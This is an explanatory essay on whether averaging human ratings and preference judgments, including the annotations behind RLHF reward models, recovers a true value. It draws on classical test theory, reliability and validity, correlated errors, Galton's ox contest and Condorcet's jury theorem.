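# Does averaging human preference judgments recover a true value? Random error, real disagreement and collective preference

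## What is being averaged, and what the average is meant to find

People often need a single answer to a question on which they differ, such as how good an essay is, how harmful a text is, or which of two policies is better. They usually ask several people and combine the answers, either by taking the mean or by going with the majority. The usual justification, taken from measurement theory, is that each answer is a true value plus some random error, and that errors in opposite directions cancel when enough answers are averaged. This works well for weighing and surveying, but people dispute whether it works for human judgments, especially judgments of value. The dispute has intensified since developers began training AI language models on such judgments.

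Suppose five people rate the harmfulness of a text on a scale from 0 to 100 and answer 62, 70, 58, 66 and 64. Five people rate another text and answer 95, 92, 94, 20 and 19. Both sets of ratings average 64. The first set (the close set) looks like five slightly unreliable measurements of one quantity somewhere in the sixties. The second set (the split set) doesn't look like that, since even the rating closest to 64 is 28 points away.

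The split set has several possible explanations. Three people may have read the text literally while two read it as satire. All five may have understood it the same way but disagreed about how much that sort of harm matters. Or two of them may have reversed the scale. The average is 64 in every case, and we cannot tell from the ratings which explanation is right. Surveying more people would not tell us either. If three fifths of the public would answer around 94 and two fifths around 20, a survey of ten thousand people would again average about 64, with a very small margin of error.

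### Ratings, comparisons and ways of combining them

A *judge* here is a person who rates an item or compares two items. People who work on data for AI systems use the word *annotator* instead. An *item* is whatever the judge evaluates, such as a text, an answer or a policy.

Judges give their answers in two main forms. A *rating* puts a single item on a scale. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 to 100. The example of a 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example of a 100 was a request for help with trafficking children. In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two items and picks the better one, sometimes also saying how much better it is.

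The simplest ways to combine answers are the average and the *majority label*, the answer that most judges gave. Some datasets use more elaborate methods. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons of AI answers for NVIDIA. Three to five judges scored each pair on a scale from −3 (one answer is much better) to 3 (the other is much better). The researchers kept the three scores that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart. Otherwise, they averaged the three scores and rounded the result.

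We can apply these rules to the two sets of ratings, counting any rating above 50 as "harmful" for the majority label.

| Rule | Close set (62, 70, 58, 66, 64) | Split set (95, 92, 94, 20, 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 64 | 64 |
| Median | 64 | 92 |
| Majority label | harmful, 5 to 0 | harmful, 3 to 2 |
| Mean of the three closest ratings | 64 | 94 |

The choice of rule hardly matters on the close set, but on the split set the three numerical rules differ by up to 30 points. Keeping only the three closest ratings gives 94, which looks certain because those ratings are nearly identical and the result doesn't show that two other people disagreed. If those two held a real minority view, a rule designed to remove mistakes has removed that view.

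Most of the current argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models on human judgments of their answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons between answers to the same request and use them to fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Reward models usually relate scores to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that a judge prefers answer A to answer B equal the score of A minus the score of B. If judges pick A in 70 percent of comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Because the standard reward model gives each answer one score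 regardless of who is judging, it in effect averages across judges even when only one judge sees each pair. Lambert describes the choices as a noisy reflection of each item's latent strength. RLHF is now one of several training stages, another of which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, but it remains the stage that deals with tone, style and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

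### Four terms

A *construct* is the property that a question is intended to measure, such as helpfulness or harmfulness. Annotators can use the same word for different constructs. In *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF data contain preferences at all, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

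*Random error* is the part of a deviation that changes unpredictably from one measurement to the next. The JCGM, the committee responsible for the international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement), defines it in terms of replicate measurements of the same quantity and adds that its expected value is "generally assumed to be zero". Both parts of this definition need care when people do the measuring. Ratings from five people are replicates, like five readings from one thermometer, only if the people are interchangeable, which is a substantial assumption.

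A *systematic difference* is one that recurs with the same judge, group, wording or kind of item. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of tests for emotional writing by language models, three human judges scored the output of eight systems on 290 items. Their mean scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Each mean is based on more than two thousand scores, so chance cannot explain the gaps. More scores from the same judges would not close them, and three other judges might well have produced a different overall average.

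A *shared bias* is a deviation in the same direction by all or most judges. It stays in the average however many people answer. A preference for longer answers is a plausible example in AI training data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier work in which judges as a group favoured them. This is a bias only if length is no part of what makes an answer good, and people disagree about that too. Checking for agreement between judges doesn't rule out a shared bias. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) notes that annotators can agree with one another while misreading the concept in the same way.

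### The argument for averaging

With these terms in hand, the case for averaging as a way of finding a true value goes as follows.

1. Each item has one value on the scale.
2. Every judge is trying to report that value.
3. The judges' deviations from that value average to zero.
4. One judge's deviation is independent of another's.

Therefore the average of the answers approaches the item's value as the number of judges grows.

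On a scale with fixed ends, the conclusion follows from these premises by the law of large numbers, without further conditions. The premise about what judges are trying to do isn't needed for this inference, but it is the main reason for believing that the deviations average to zero. People who aim at the same target and miss by accident will tend to miss on all sides of it, whereas people with different targets have no particular reason to centre on any one of them.

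Any of the premises can fail while the others hold, so evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

If the premise that each item has one value is false, the other premises strictly fail too, because they refer to that value. But people can still try honestly to give a right answer, and their answers can still scatter independently around a centre. For example, a thousand people asked how many hours a unicorn sleeps may all do their best, and their answers may scatter evenly and independently around nine. The average will be very stable, even though there is no true value for it to estimate.

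Some tasks ask judges for their own views, which breaks the premise that they are trying to report the item's value. Li and colleagues told their judges to place each request between two example requests according to their own values and judgment. Two judges who follow that instruction can differ by 60 points even though both did the task correctly. The same is true whenever judges are asked which answer they prefer. Each request might still have one correct harmfulness score, with personal views distributed evenly around it, but this would need evidence, since nothing in the task makes it likely.

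Deviations can fail to average to zero simply because the scale has ends. If an item's true value is 100, every error must be downwards. As a check on their judges, Li and colleagues included three requests they regarded as unambiguously harmful and three they regarded as unambiguously benign, and the average ratings were about 92 and 7. Some of the gap between these averages and the ends of the scale may be real, since the example of a 100 was extreme. But one-sided error would produce the same pattern, even with a million judges who all understood the question and wanted to answer it correctly.

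Judges' errors are not independent when they share a source. Wang and colleagues encouraged their judges to check facts on the internet, so several judges of the same pair may consult the same mistaken page. If three do, their answers provide only as much information as one. Such errors need not favor one direction across many items, but they don't cancel on the item being judged.

### How far practice relies on the argument

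People can average judgments without believing any of this. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams, and several said they thought some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but needed a single label for the next step. One can also defend an average as a fair compromise between people who disagree. That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't claim that the average finds a true value. A compromise has to be acceptable to the people it binds, so it matters a great deal who was on the panel, whereas if everyone is measuring the same thing, it matters only whether the panel was accurate.

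The way dataset makers handle disagreement suggests that many of them are trying to measure a true value. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism labels in several Arabic dialects, reports that annotated datasets have traditionally been built on the assumption that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise to be removed by aggregation. It adds that researchers increasingly question this assumption. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) find that treating all disagreement as noise is common in machine learning. They trace the underlying equation (observed answer equals true value plus error) to classical test theory, the standard account of test scores in psychology.

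Two predecessors of the NVIDIA dataset filtered their annotations. *HelpSteer2* (2024) excluded roughly half of them on various grounds of quality, while acknowledging that some differences between annotators come from subjectivity or individual preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) kept the three most similar judgments for each item and dropped items where even those were far apart. It reports that this raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, to 0.843, and treats the result as a sign that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement. But removing outliers raises agreement whether or not the people who disagreed were wrong. There is a case for such filters, since some outliers are careless clicks, which make bad training data. But the filter removes answers for being unusual, and an unusual answer is probably a mistake only if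 the premises above are roughly true of the item.

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgments behind *HelpSteer2*, including those left out of the published version, and found that judges disagreed about which answer was better in 24 percent of pairs. In MultiPref, another collection, which has four judges for each pair, the figure was 39 percent. Pairs where every judge saw a tie or only a slight difference were not counted as disagreements. Zhang and colleagues also describe taking the majority vote as standard when developers train reward models on judgments from several people.

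Critics have stated RLHF's assumptions most explicitly. Ghafouri and colleagues find that the standard procedure implicitly assumes three things: each person has a preference about a given response, the annotation task validly captures that preference, and aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They note that researchers who regard some disagreement as legitimate have already criticized the third assumption a good deal, and they direct their own criticism, and their experiments with near-identical items, at the first two.

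They still consider the model a reasonable approximation under three conditions. The construct must be well defined, so that annotators share an understanding of what they are evaluating. Attitudes must be stable, meaning that annotators already have views that persist across time and context. Elicitation must be valid, meaning that the interface captures the construct without systematic distortion. They think many RLHF tasks plausibly meet all three, particularly where one answer is clearly better than the other. When the conditions hold, they write, disagreement is mainly random error and aggregation recovers the signal.

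That last step seems too quick. The three conditions concern whether each judge has a view, whether it is about the right thing, and whether it is recorded accurately. None of them requires the judges to agree. Five people can share a definition of harm, hold settled opinions about it, have those opinions recorded perfectly, and answer 95, 92, 94, 20 and 19. The data then contain no random error, yet the average, 64, matches none of their opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for this elsewhere in the paper, where they recommend methods that represent several viewpoints once the preferences have been shown to be genuine. But the conditions as stated omit the premise that each item has one value for everyone. In the three-part model, that premise appears only in the word "the" in "the true signal".

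## True scores: what the model says a rating is made of

The word "true" in "the true signal" comes from classical test theory, where it has a technical meaning that is easy to mistake for the ordinary one. The theory's central equation is

observed score = true score + error.

The model fits every set of answers, including answers to nonsense questions, because of how the theory defines its terms. It is therefore not a claim about how answers come about, although it looks like one.

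### From planets to Mr Brown

The equation comes from the theory of errors, which astronomers used. Borsboom explains the reasoning in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, a dissertation on the foundations of psychological testing. An astronomer measures the position of a distant planet several times and gets slightly different readings, because the weather, the instrument and many other small influences disturb each one. These influences are accidental and push readings in one direction about as often as in the other, so the errors tend to cancel and the mean is a good estimate of where the planet is. The planet has a position whether or not anyone measures it, and the assumption that errors average to zero could be false, as it would be if the telescope were badly mounted.

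Psychologists couldn't simply ask someone the same question many times and average the answers, because people remember their earlier answers, learn from the repetition and get tired. Lord and Novick, whose 1968 book gave classical test theory its standard form, avoided this problem with a thought experiment borrowed from Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, erases his memory of the question, and asks again, many times. Mr Brown isn't certain how he feels, so his answers vary. His true score is the expected value of his answers, meaning their long-run average over this imaginary series.

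Suppose Mr Brown would say yes 70 percent of the time, and we count a yes as 1 and a no as 0. The rest of the theory follows in three steps.

1. The true score *t* is the expected value of the observed score *X*, so *t* = E[*X*]. For Mr Brown, *t* is 0.7.
2. The error *e* is whatever remains, so *e* = *X* − *t*. When he says yes the error is 0.3, and when he says no it is −0.7.
3. The expected error is therefore E[*e*] = E[*X*] − *t* = *t* − *t* = 0. For Mr Brown, 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0.

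We would get zero in the last step whatever percentage we chose for Mr Brown. The astronomers assumed that errors average to zero and inferred that the mean estimates the planet's position. Lord and Novick instead defined the true score as the mean, which makes the average error zero by definition. Borsboom says of this reversal that "the theory becomes a tautology". Specialists acknowledge this openly. For example, *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation*, a technical paper that uses the theory, calls its definition of the true score "a conveniently chosen mathematical definition".

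The argument for averaging assumes that judges' deviations from an item's value average to zero. If "value" means the expected answer, this is true by definition, but the conclusion is then only that the average of many answers approaches the expected answer. If "value" means how harmful the text is, the conclusion is much more interesting, because the average would approach the text's harmfulness, but the assumption is no longer true by definition and needs evidence.

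### From testing people to labelling texts

Lord and Novick were writing about tests of people. Chew and colleagues show what changes when machine-learning researchers apply the same model to labels. The classical version is

Yᵢₜ = μᵢ + εᵢₜ,

where Yᵢₜ is the answer that person *i* gives on occasion *t*, μᵢ is that person's true value and εᵢₜ is the error. Their example is a survey about television. Someone who watches three hours a day might report two hours on one occasion and four on another, and that variation is error. Someone else watches none. The difference between three hours and none is what the survey is for.

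The version for labelling is

Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ,

where *j* is the item. The true value now belongs to the item, and the person who answers appears only in the error term. Lasting differences between people, which were the signal in the television survey, have become part of the noise.

The same numbers can support either reading. Suppose three judges rate the harmfulness of three texts.

| | Text A | Text B | Text C | Judge's mean |
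|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Judge 2 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Judge 3 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Text's mean | 80 | 50 | 30 | |

A psychologist studying how sensitive people are to harmful language would use the right-hand column and conclude that Judge 2 is the most sensitive of the three. Someone building a dataset would use the bottom row and treat Judge 2's high ratings as error. The choice between these uses depends on what the analyst wants to know, not on anything in the table.

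Moving from people to items also changes what counts as a repetition. Mr Brown's true score is an average over imaginary repetitions with Mr Brown. For an item's true value to be an average in the same sense, the repetitions have to include other judges, and someone has to decide which judges to include.

Borsboom noticed a version of this difficulty in the original theory when he asked what changes between Mr Brown's repetitions of the test. If nothing changes, there is no explanation for why his answers vary. If anything may change, the repetitions could include Mr Brown taking the test under water or becoming a different person. If only some things may change, someone has to choose which, and that choice determines what counts as random error.

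Borsboom offers a change in who is answering as an absurd extreme, but in labelling each new answer normally comes from a different person. When the judge's identity varies, a settled moral disagreement between two judges counts as random error because of how someone set up the model, not because anyone has found the disagreement to be accidental.

One can avoid this by saying that μⱼ is simply the correct label, whatever anyone would answer. That restores the astronomers' situation, in which the errors may or may not average to zero. Chew and colleagues also offer an alternative in which each judge has a separate true value for each item. In their illustration, one annotator marks the sentence "You're being ridiculous" as offensive on two occasions, and another marks it as not offensive on both. With a single true label, at least one of them must be wrong twice. With individual true values,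 neither has made a mistake. (They also divide the error term into several components, which matter when we come to kinds of disagreement.)

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists mostly use classical test theory to estimate *reliability*, the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. If the true scores in a group have a variance of 80 and the errors have a variance of 20, the observed scores have a variance of 100 and the reliability is 0.8.

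As Borsboom stresses, reliability depends on the group as well as on the test. If people whose true scores have a variance of only 5 take the same test, the reliability falls to 0.2, although the errors are as large as before. The same arithmetic applies to ratings of texts. Even rather erratic judges will produce high reliability on a dataset that mixes questions about the weather with requests for help with trafficking children, but the same judges will produce much lower reliability on a dataset of borderline requests. High reliability for a whole dataset is therefore weak evidence of how precisely people judged its difficult items.

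It also leaves open whether they were judging harm, which is a question of *validity*. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if and only if its scores do in fact measure that attribute. A bathroom scale gives very reliable readings, but it is not a valid test of intelligence.

Borsboom's main complaint is that people confuse the true score with the *construct score*, the value of the property they want to measure. He illustrates the difference with a deliberately silly test made up of the statement "I would like to be a military leader", a sum to work out, and the statement "I am over six feet tall". The tester adds up the item scores and multiplies the total by the number of letters in the person's name. Everyone has a true score on this test, because we can imagine giving it to them repeatedly, brainwashing them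 in between, and averaging the results. The question of how many hours a unicorn sleeps has a true score for the same reason. Borsboom's test would probably also be highly reliable, because people differ a lot in height and name length and would give nearly the same answers each time. But the scores presumably don't measure anything worth knowing.

One could close the gap by defining the construct as the true score. This amounts to *operationalism*, the view that a theoretical term means nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. Borsboom and his co-authors point out that every test then becomes valid, but only for its own true score. IQ tests would measure intelligence by definition, but each would measure a different intelligence. Similarly, a harm rating from 0 to 100 and a yes/no question about harm would measure two different constructs, and rewording either question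 would create a third. Few people who collect such ratings would accept that. They usually want to know about harm, and regard the wording as a better or worse way of asking about it.

The alternative is to treat the construct as existing outside the model, so that true scores may or may not correspond to it. Borsboom (2009) argues in *Latent variables* that without a strongly operationalist view, it is hard even to maintain that classical test theory is a theory of measurement.

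### A harmful text with a true score of 0.9

True scores and construct scores can differ even when the construct is real and the judges understand it perfectly. Suppose a text is harmful, and ratings are scored 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless". A judge calls texts like this one harmful 90 percent of the time and mistakenly calls them harmless the other 10 percent. The text's true score, which is the judge's expected answer, is 0.9, but its construct score is 1.

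The judge's errors relative to 0.9 must average to zero, because 0.9 is the judge's average answer. Relative to 1, the error is 0 in nine cases out of ten and −1 in the tenth. These errors average −0.1, because no answer can be above 1 to offset the −1.

Suppose the same judge also calls harmless texts harmful 20 percent of the time. The expected answer for a harmless text is then 0.2, but the text's actual value is 0, so the errors around the actual value average +0.2.

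| Text | Actual value | Expected answer | Mean error around expected answer | Mean error around actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Harmless | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

The error therefore depends on whether the text is actually harmful. It can only be negative for harmful texts and only positive for harmless ones, so for either kind, it averages to zero around the actual value only if the judge never makes a mistake.

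The effect on a whole dataset can be large. If 100 of 1,000 texts are harmful, we should expect this judge to label about 90 of them harmful, along with about 180 of the 900 harmless texts. The judge would then label about 27 percent of the texts harmful, when the correct figure is 10 percent. Averaging the labels of a thousand judges with the same error rates would also give about 27 percent.

Borsboom adapts a medical example from Lord and Novick. At the time, only an autopsy could settle whether a patient had Alzheimer's disease, so any diagnosis during the patient's life could be wrong. If a diagnostic procedure detects 80 percent of the people who have the disease, everyone with the disease has a true score of 0.8, but this doesn't mean that they have 80 percent of the disease. Lord and Novick state in their book that true scores and construct scores do not in general agree.

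The average can still be useful. Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can work out that a long-run average of 0.9 points to a harmful text, but those rates have to come from outside classical test theory. Chew and colleagues handle yes/no labels by applying the additive equation to an unobserved tendency to give the correct label. A *link function* then converts that tendency into a probability between 0 and 1. This solves the problem of having no room above 1, but it assumes that there is a correct label.

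The example also doesn't show that true scores and construct scores always differ. They can be equal on a continuous scale with room for error on both sides. Borsboom says they would coincide if the test is valid, the scale is continuous, the attribute is stable, and deviations over actual repetitions come from many independent factors. He says the number of psychological measurement procedures that meet these conditions "equals zero". This seems too strong, because he doesn't survey the procedures, and errors can average to zero without having many independent sources. But someone who treats a mean rating of 64 as a text's harmfulness still needs a reason to think that the ratings' deviations from the text's harmfulness average to zero, and the equation doesn't provide one.

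### The average answer and the value of something else

For any item, question and population of judges, each person in the population would give some answer, or some average answer if their answers vary. These answers have a mean, and a large enough random sample will estimate it as closely as anyone likes. This requires almost no assumptions about the judges, who might be careful, confused or joking.

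That mean describes how the population answers the question on average. It may or may not also measure something else, such as the harmfulness of the text or the probability that someone will get hurt. That is a question of validity, and a larger sample doesn't help to answer it.

In the split set of ratings, three people rated the text near 94 and two rated it near 20. If the public divides in the same proportions, its mean rating is 64.4. In a country where the proportions are reversed, the mean is 49.6. Surveys of the same text in the two countries can both be perfectly accurate, because they measure different populations. But if the text has a single degree of harmfulness, at least one of these means doesn't equal it, and classical test theory gives us no way to tell which.

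Sometimes the population mean is what people want to measure. If a broadcaster wants to know how offensive its audience will find a joke on average, the audience's mean answer is very close to being the construct, and the remaining worries are about sampling and honest answers. A company that wants to know whether a set of instructions will get someone killed might use the same 0–100 scale and averaging software, but the whole population could be wrong about the answer.

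### The case for adding up answers

Borsboom is among those who defend simple sums and averages. In *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* (2024), Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom respond to psychometricians who want to replace the sum score, a person's total points across all questions, with estimates from more elaborate statistical models.

Their main argument is that sum scores can order groups of people by an unobserved quantity (a *latent variable*, such as arithmetic ability), even if we never estimate it. Suppose that a single such quantity lies behind the answers to a set of right/wrong questions. Suppose also that having more of it never makes a correct answer to any question less likely, and that among people with the same amount of it, answers to different questions are independent. Then people with higher sum scores have at least as much of the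 quantity on average, and at least as large a share of them exceed any given level of it. For questions with more than two possible scores, this usually holds approximately.

They also ran a simulation in which they knew each person's real position on the latent variable, and checked how well the sum score and a standard statistical estimate each correlated with that position. In many cases the sum score did better, often by a good margin when the estimate assumed the wrong shape for the relation between the latent variable and the answers.

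The theorem is about people answering questions, but the same mathematics applies to labelling if texts replace the people and judges replace the questions. If each judge's chance of saying "harmful" never falls as a text's real harmfulness rises, and the same judges label every text, then the number of "harmful" votes puts the texts in the right order, apart from random error, even if some judges are stricter than others. A hundred judges with the error rates given above would cast about 90 "harmful" votes for a harmful text and about 20 for a harmless one. That order is enough for choosing the less harmful of two texts, although the vote shares of 0.9 and 0.2 are not the texts' actual values.

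The condition about judges fails when they respond to the same feature in opposite ways. For example, some judges may find detailed advice on using an illegal drug more harmful than vague advice, because it makes drug use easier, while others find it less harmful, because vague advice gets people hurt. The number of "harmful" votes then depends on how many judges of each sort are on the panel. The condition can also hold for the wrong quantity. If every judge reacts to rude language, the votes will rank texts very well by rudeness, whatever the judges were asked.

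Sijtsma and colleagues also defend classical test theory, but as a theory of measurement error "and nothing else". They say they do not assume that scores have any meaning or that true scores coincide with psychological attributes. They point out that one could add up a person's blood pressure, driving speed, arithmetic score and anxiety score, and the theory's theorems about reliability would still apply. Borsboom makes a similar point with the silly test, but Sijtsma and colleagues present this generality as a strength, which it is as long as nobody assumes that a reliable total must measure something.

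Averaging can also be defended without a latent variable. A sum can serve as an index, like the Amsterdam stock exchange's AEX, which people use to follow the market without assuming it measures a hidden quantity. An average harm rating could be useful in the same way, for instance if it predicted complaints from users. That would be a claim about prediction, and someone would have to check it.

The defence therefore does not refute Borsboom's critique. It describes conditions under which a sum score tracks the order of something other than itself, and those conditions come from latent-variable models. Sijtsma and colleagues say that these models give the sum score a theoretical basis that classical test theory does not, since classical test theory alone offers only "measurement by fiat", in which a score measures an attribute because someone has declared that it does.

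McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, had no major disagreement with the argument for sum scores but questioned whether they would improve research in practice. He worried, among other things, that researchers without psychometric training would use them and skip the analysis that should come first. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, largely accept this. They write that using a sum score responsibly often requires first showing that a latent-variable model fits the data, though they think a sum can sometimes be useful without one. They also report that such models usually don't fit well when researchers test their assumptions seriously, so users have to tolerate some discrepancy. Chew and colleagues likewise say that before treating a consensus label as the truth, researchers should check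 whether the annotators behave as if they are all measuring the same thing.

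## When averaging many judgments removes error

Suppose the annotators pass that check, so the item has one value, every judge is trying to report it, and their answers differ only because people make mistakes. Averaging should then help, and we can calculate how much. The benefit depends heavily on whether the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

### How much error stays in an average

Suppose the deviations of *n* judges from the item's value each have mean zero and variance *s*², and any two judges' deviations have correlation *r*.

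1. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. Here there are *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*².
2. The average is the sum divided by *n*, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by *n*².
3. The variance of the average is therefore [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*², which simplifies to *s*²(1/*n* + *r*(*n* − 1)/*n*).

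If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the variance is *s*²/*n*, so quadrupling the number of judges halves the standard deviation. If *r* is 1, all the judges give the same answer, and the variance stays at *s*² however many there are. If *r* is between 0 and 1, adding judges lowers the variance towards *rs*², but never below it.

Suppose each judge's standard deviation is 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

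| Judges | Standard deviation of the average, *r* = 0 | Standard deviation of the average, *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.3 |

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.1, which most people wouldn't see in a scatter plot, an unlimited number of judges can do no better than ten independent ones. For a correlation of *r*, the limit is 1/*r* independent judges. Five judges remove nearly half of the standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 removes about a quarter of a point. Someone with money for 900 more judges would do better to spend it on finding a few whose errors have different sources.

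Each deviation has two parts, one that all the judges share on that item and one that is the judge's own. With *r* at 0.1, the shared part has a variance of 40 and the private part a variance of 360. Averaging removes the private part, but the floor remains because averaging leaves the shared part, such as the effect of a web page that is wrong about one item.

A shared bias is worse, because it has the same direction on every item. The formula applies to deviations with a mean of zero, so it leaves this bias out. If independent judges all rate ten points too high, the expected squared error is the variance plus 10². The typical error of the average is then 13.4 points with five judges and 10.2 with a hundred, and it never falls below 10.

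The correlation between judges' errors, *r*, is hard to measure because it is not the same as the correlation between their ratings. Ratings across a dataset correlate partly because some texts are more harmful than others, and to subtract that part we would need to know how harmful the texts really are.

The formula also assumes that all judges are equally precise. Suppose two independent judges have standard deviations of 10 and 20. Their plain average has a standard deviation of 11.2, so it is less precise than the first judge's estimate alone. The standard remedy is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance. This gives the first judge four times the weight of the second and lowers the standard deviation to 8.9.

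Whether unequal weights are acceptable depends on whether the average is meant as an estimate or a compromise. Equal weights are natural in a compromise. For an estimate, Pitis and Zhang (2020) argue in *Objective Social Choice* that better-informed and more diverse opinions should count for more, though they add that this would raise fairness concerns in settings such as national elections.

### Galton's ox

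The standard example of successful averaging is a weight-guessing competition that the statistician Francis Galton described in *Vox Populi* (1907). At the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth, competitors paid sixpence for a card and wrote down what they thought a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The closest guesses won prizes. Galton borrowed the cards, threw out 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the remaining 787. He reported that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the dressed ox weighed 1,198, an error of 9 pounds, or 0.8 percent.

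Both weights were slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's working papers and found that the median guess was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197, so the median was 11 pounds too high. Galton had miscopied the ox's weight in his draft, and when he corrected the arithmetic, he changed the wrong number. The mean, which Galton published three weeks later after a reader asked about it, was 1,197 pounds, the same as the ox's weight.

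The 787 guesses of the ox's weight had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds. If the errors were independent and unbiased, the mean would typically miss by about 2 pounds. If the errors had a correlation of 0.1, it would typically miss by about 20. The mean was exactly right, which suggests that the competitors shared very little error. But this is only one contest, and a crowd with a good deal of shared error will sometimes be accurate by chance. The contest is also famous partly because the mean was so accurate, so it may not be typical.

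The premises probably held in the Plymouth contest. The ox had a true weight, which anyone could learn by putting the carcass on a scale. Galton thought that the entry fee deterred practical jokers and that the prizes made people try. He also noted that no speeches had influenced the guesses.

Galton was less sure who the competitors were. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that the guesses reflected expert rather than popular judgment. Galton replied that there were too many competitors for most to be experts, that some guesses were wildly wrong, and that people who know little about horses still bet on races. But he admitted, "I have no facts whereby to test the truth of my inference", and suggested that future cards ask for the competitor's occupation.

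The guesses were also lopsided, with the low ones further from the middle than the high ones. Only one person guessed the exact weight, and that card ranked 353rd from the lowest, so 434 people (55 percent) guessed too high. If the same people had voted on whether the ox weighed more than 1,200 pounds, the majority would have said yes and been wrong, even though the mean of their guesses was exactly right. Because a crowd's majority vote can be wrong even when its mean is accurate, voting needs its own analysis.

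### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first such analysis in 1785. His theorem concerns a choice between two options, such as convicting or acquitting a defendant, and makes three assumptions:

- One of the options is correct, whatever anyone thinks.
- Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half.
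- Whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are.

A larger group (with an odd number of members to avoid ties) is therefore more likely to reach a correct majority, and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, calculates the probability that a majority is right. If each voter is independently right with probability *p*, the probability that exactly *h* of *n* voters are right is the number of ways to choose *h* people from *n*, times *pʰ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʰ. Summing this over every *h* above *n*/2 gives the probability of a correct majority. When *p* is 0.6, it is about 75 percent for 11 voters and 98 percent for 101.

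Grossi's proof shows why extra voters help. Suppose two people join a group of 11. They can change the outcome only if the first 11 split six to five. They correct the decision if the six were wrong and both newcomers are right, and they reverse a correct decision if the six were right and both newcomers are wrong. The first case is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely as the second, or 1.5 times when *p* is 0.6.

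If *p* is below one half, the same argument shows that adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right, because each voter is more likely to pick the wrong option. With *p* at 0.4, the majority among 11 voters is right about 25 percent of the time, and the majority among 101 only about 2 percent. If *p* is exactly one half, adding voters makes no difference.

Majority voting is useful for yes/no labels because it doesn't require errors to average to zero. The judge described earlier, with error rates of 10 and 20 percent, labeled about 27 percent of the texts harmful when only 10 percent were. If 11 independent judges with the same error rates vote on each text instead, the majority will label about 11 percent of the texts harmful.

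The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a similar result by Morreau for scales with several grades. If judges grade independently, the median grade converges on the correct one when the gap between the probabilities of grading too high and too low is smaller than the probability of grading correctly. Suppose each judge has a 30 percent chance of grading correctly, a 45 percent chance of grading too high and a 25 percent chance of grading too low. The gap is 20 points, which is less than 30. In a large panel, the median will almost certainly be correct because neither the high nor the low grades will make up half of the total. The condition is harder to meet at the ends of the scale, where all the mistakes go one way.

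The assumption of equal accuracy matters too. A judge who is right 90 percent of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two others who are each right 55 percent of the time, because the majority is right only about 75 percent of the time.

### When voters share evidence

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to defend. People who never communicate can still hear the same witness or read the same article, so secret ballots don't guarantee independence.

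An opinion leader can remove the benefit of adding more voters. Suppose every voter, including the leader, is right 60 percent of the time when judging alone, but each of the others has a 30 percent chance of copying the leader. When the leader is wrong, each of the others is right only if they don't copy (70 percent) and then judge correctly (60 percent), a 42 percent chance overall. The majority of a very large crowd will then almost certainly be wrong, while it will almost certainly be right when the leader is right. So the majority of millions of voters is correct 60 percent of the time, just like the leader alone. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems*, large groups in this model approach certainty only if the probability of copying is below 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is each voter's chance of being right alone. Here that threshold is one sixth.

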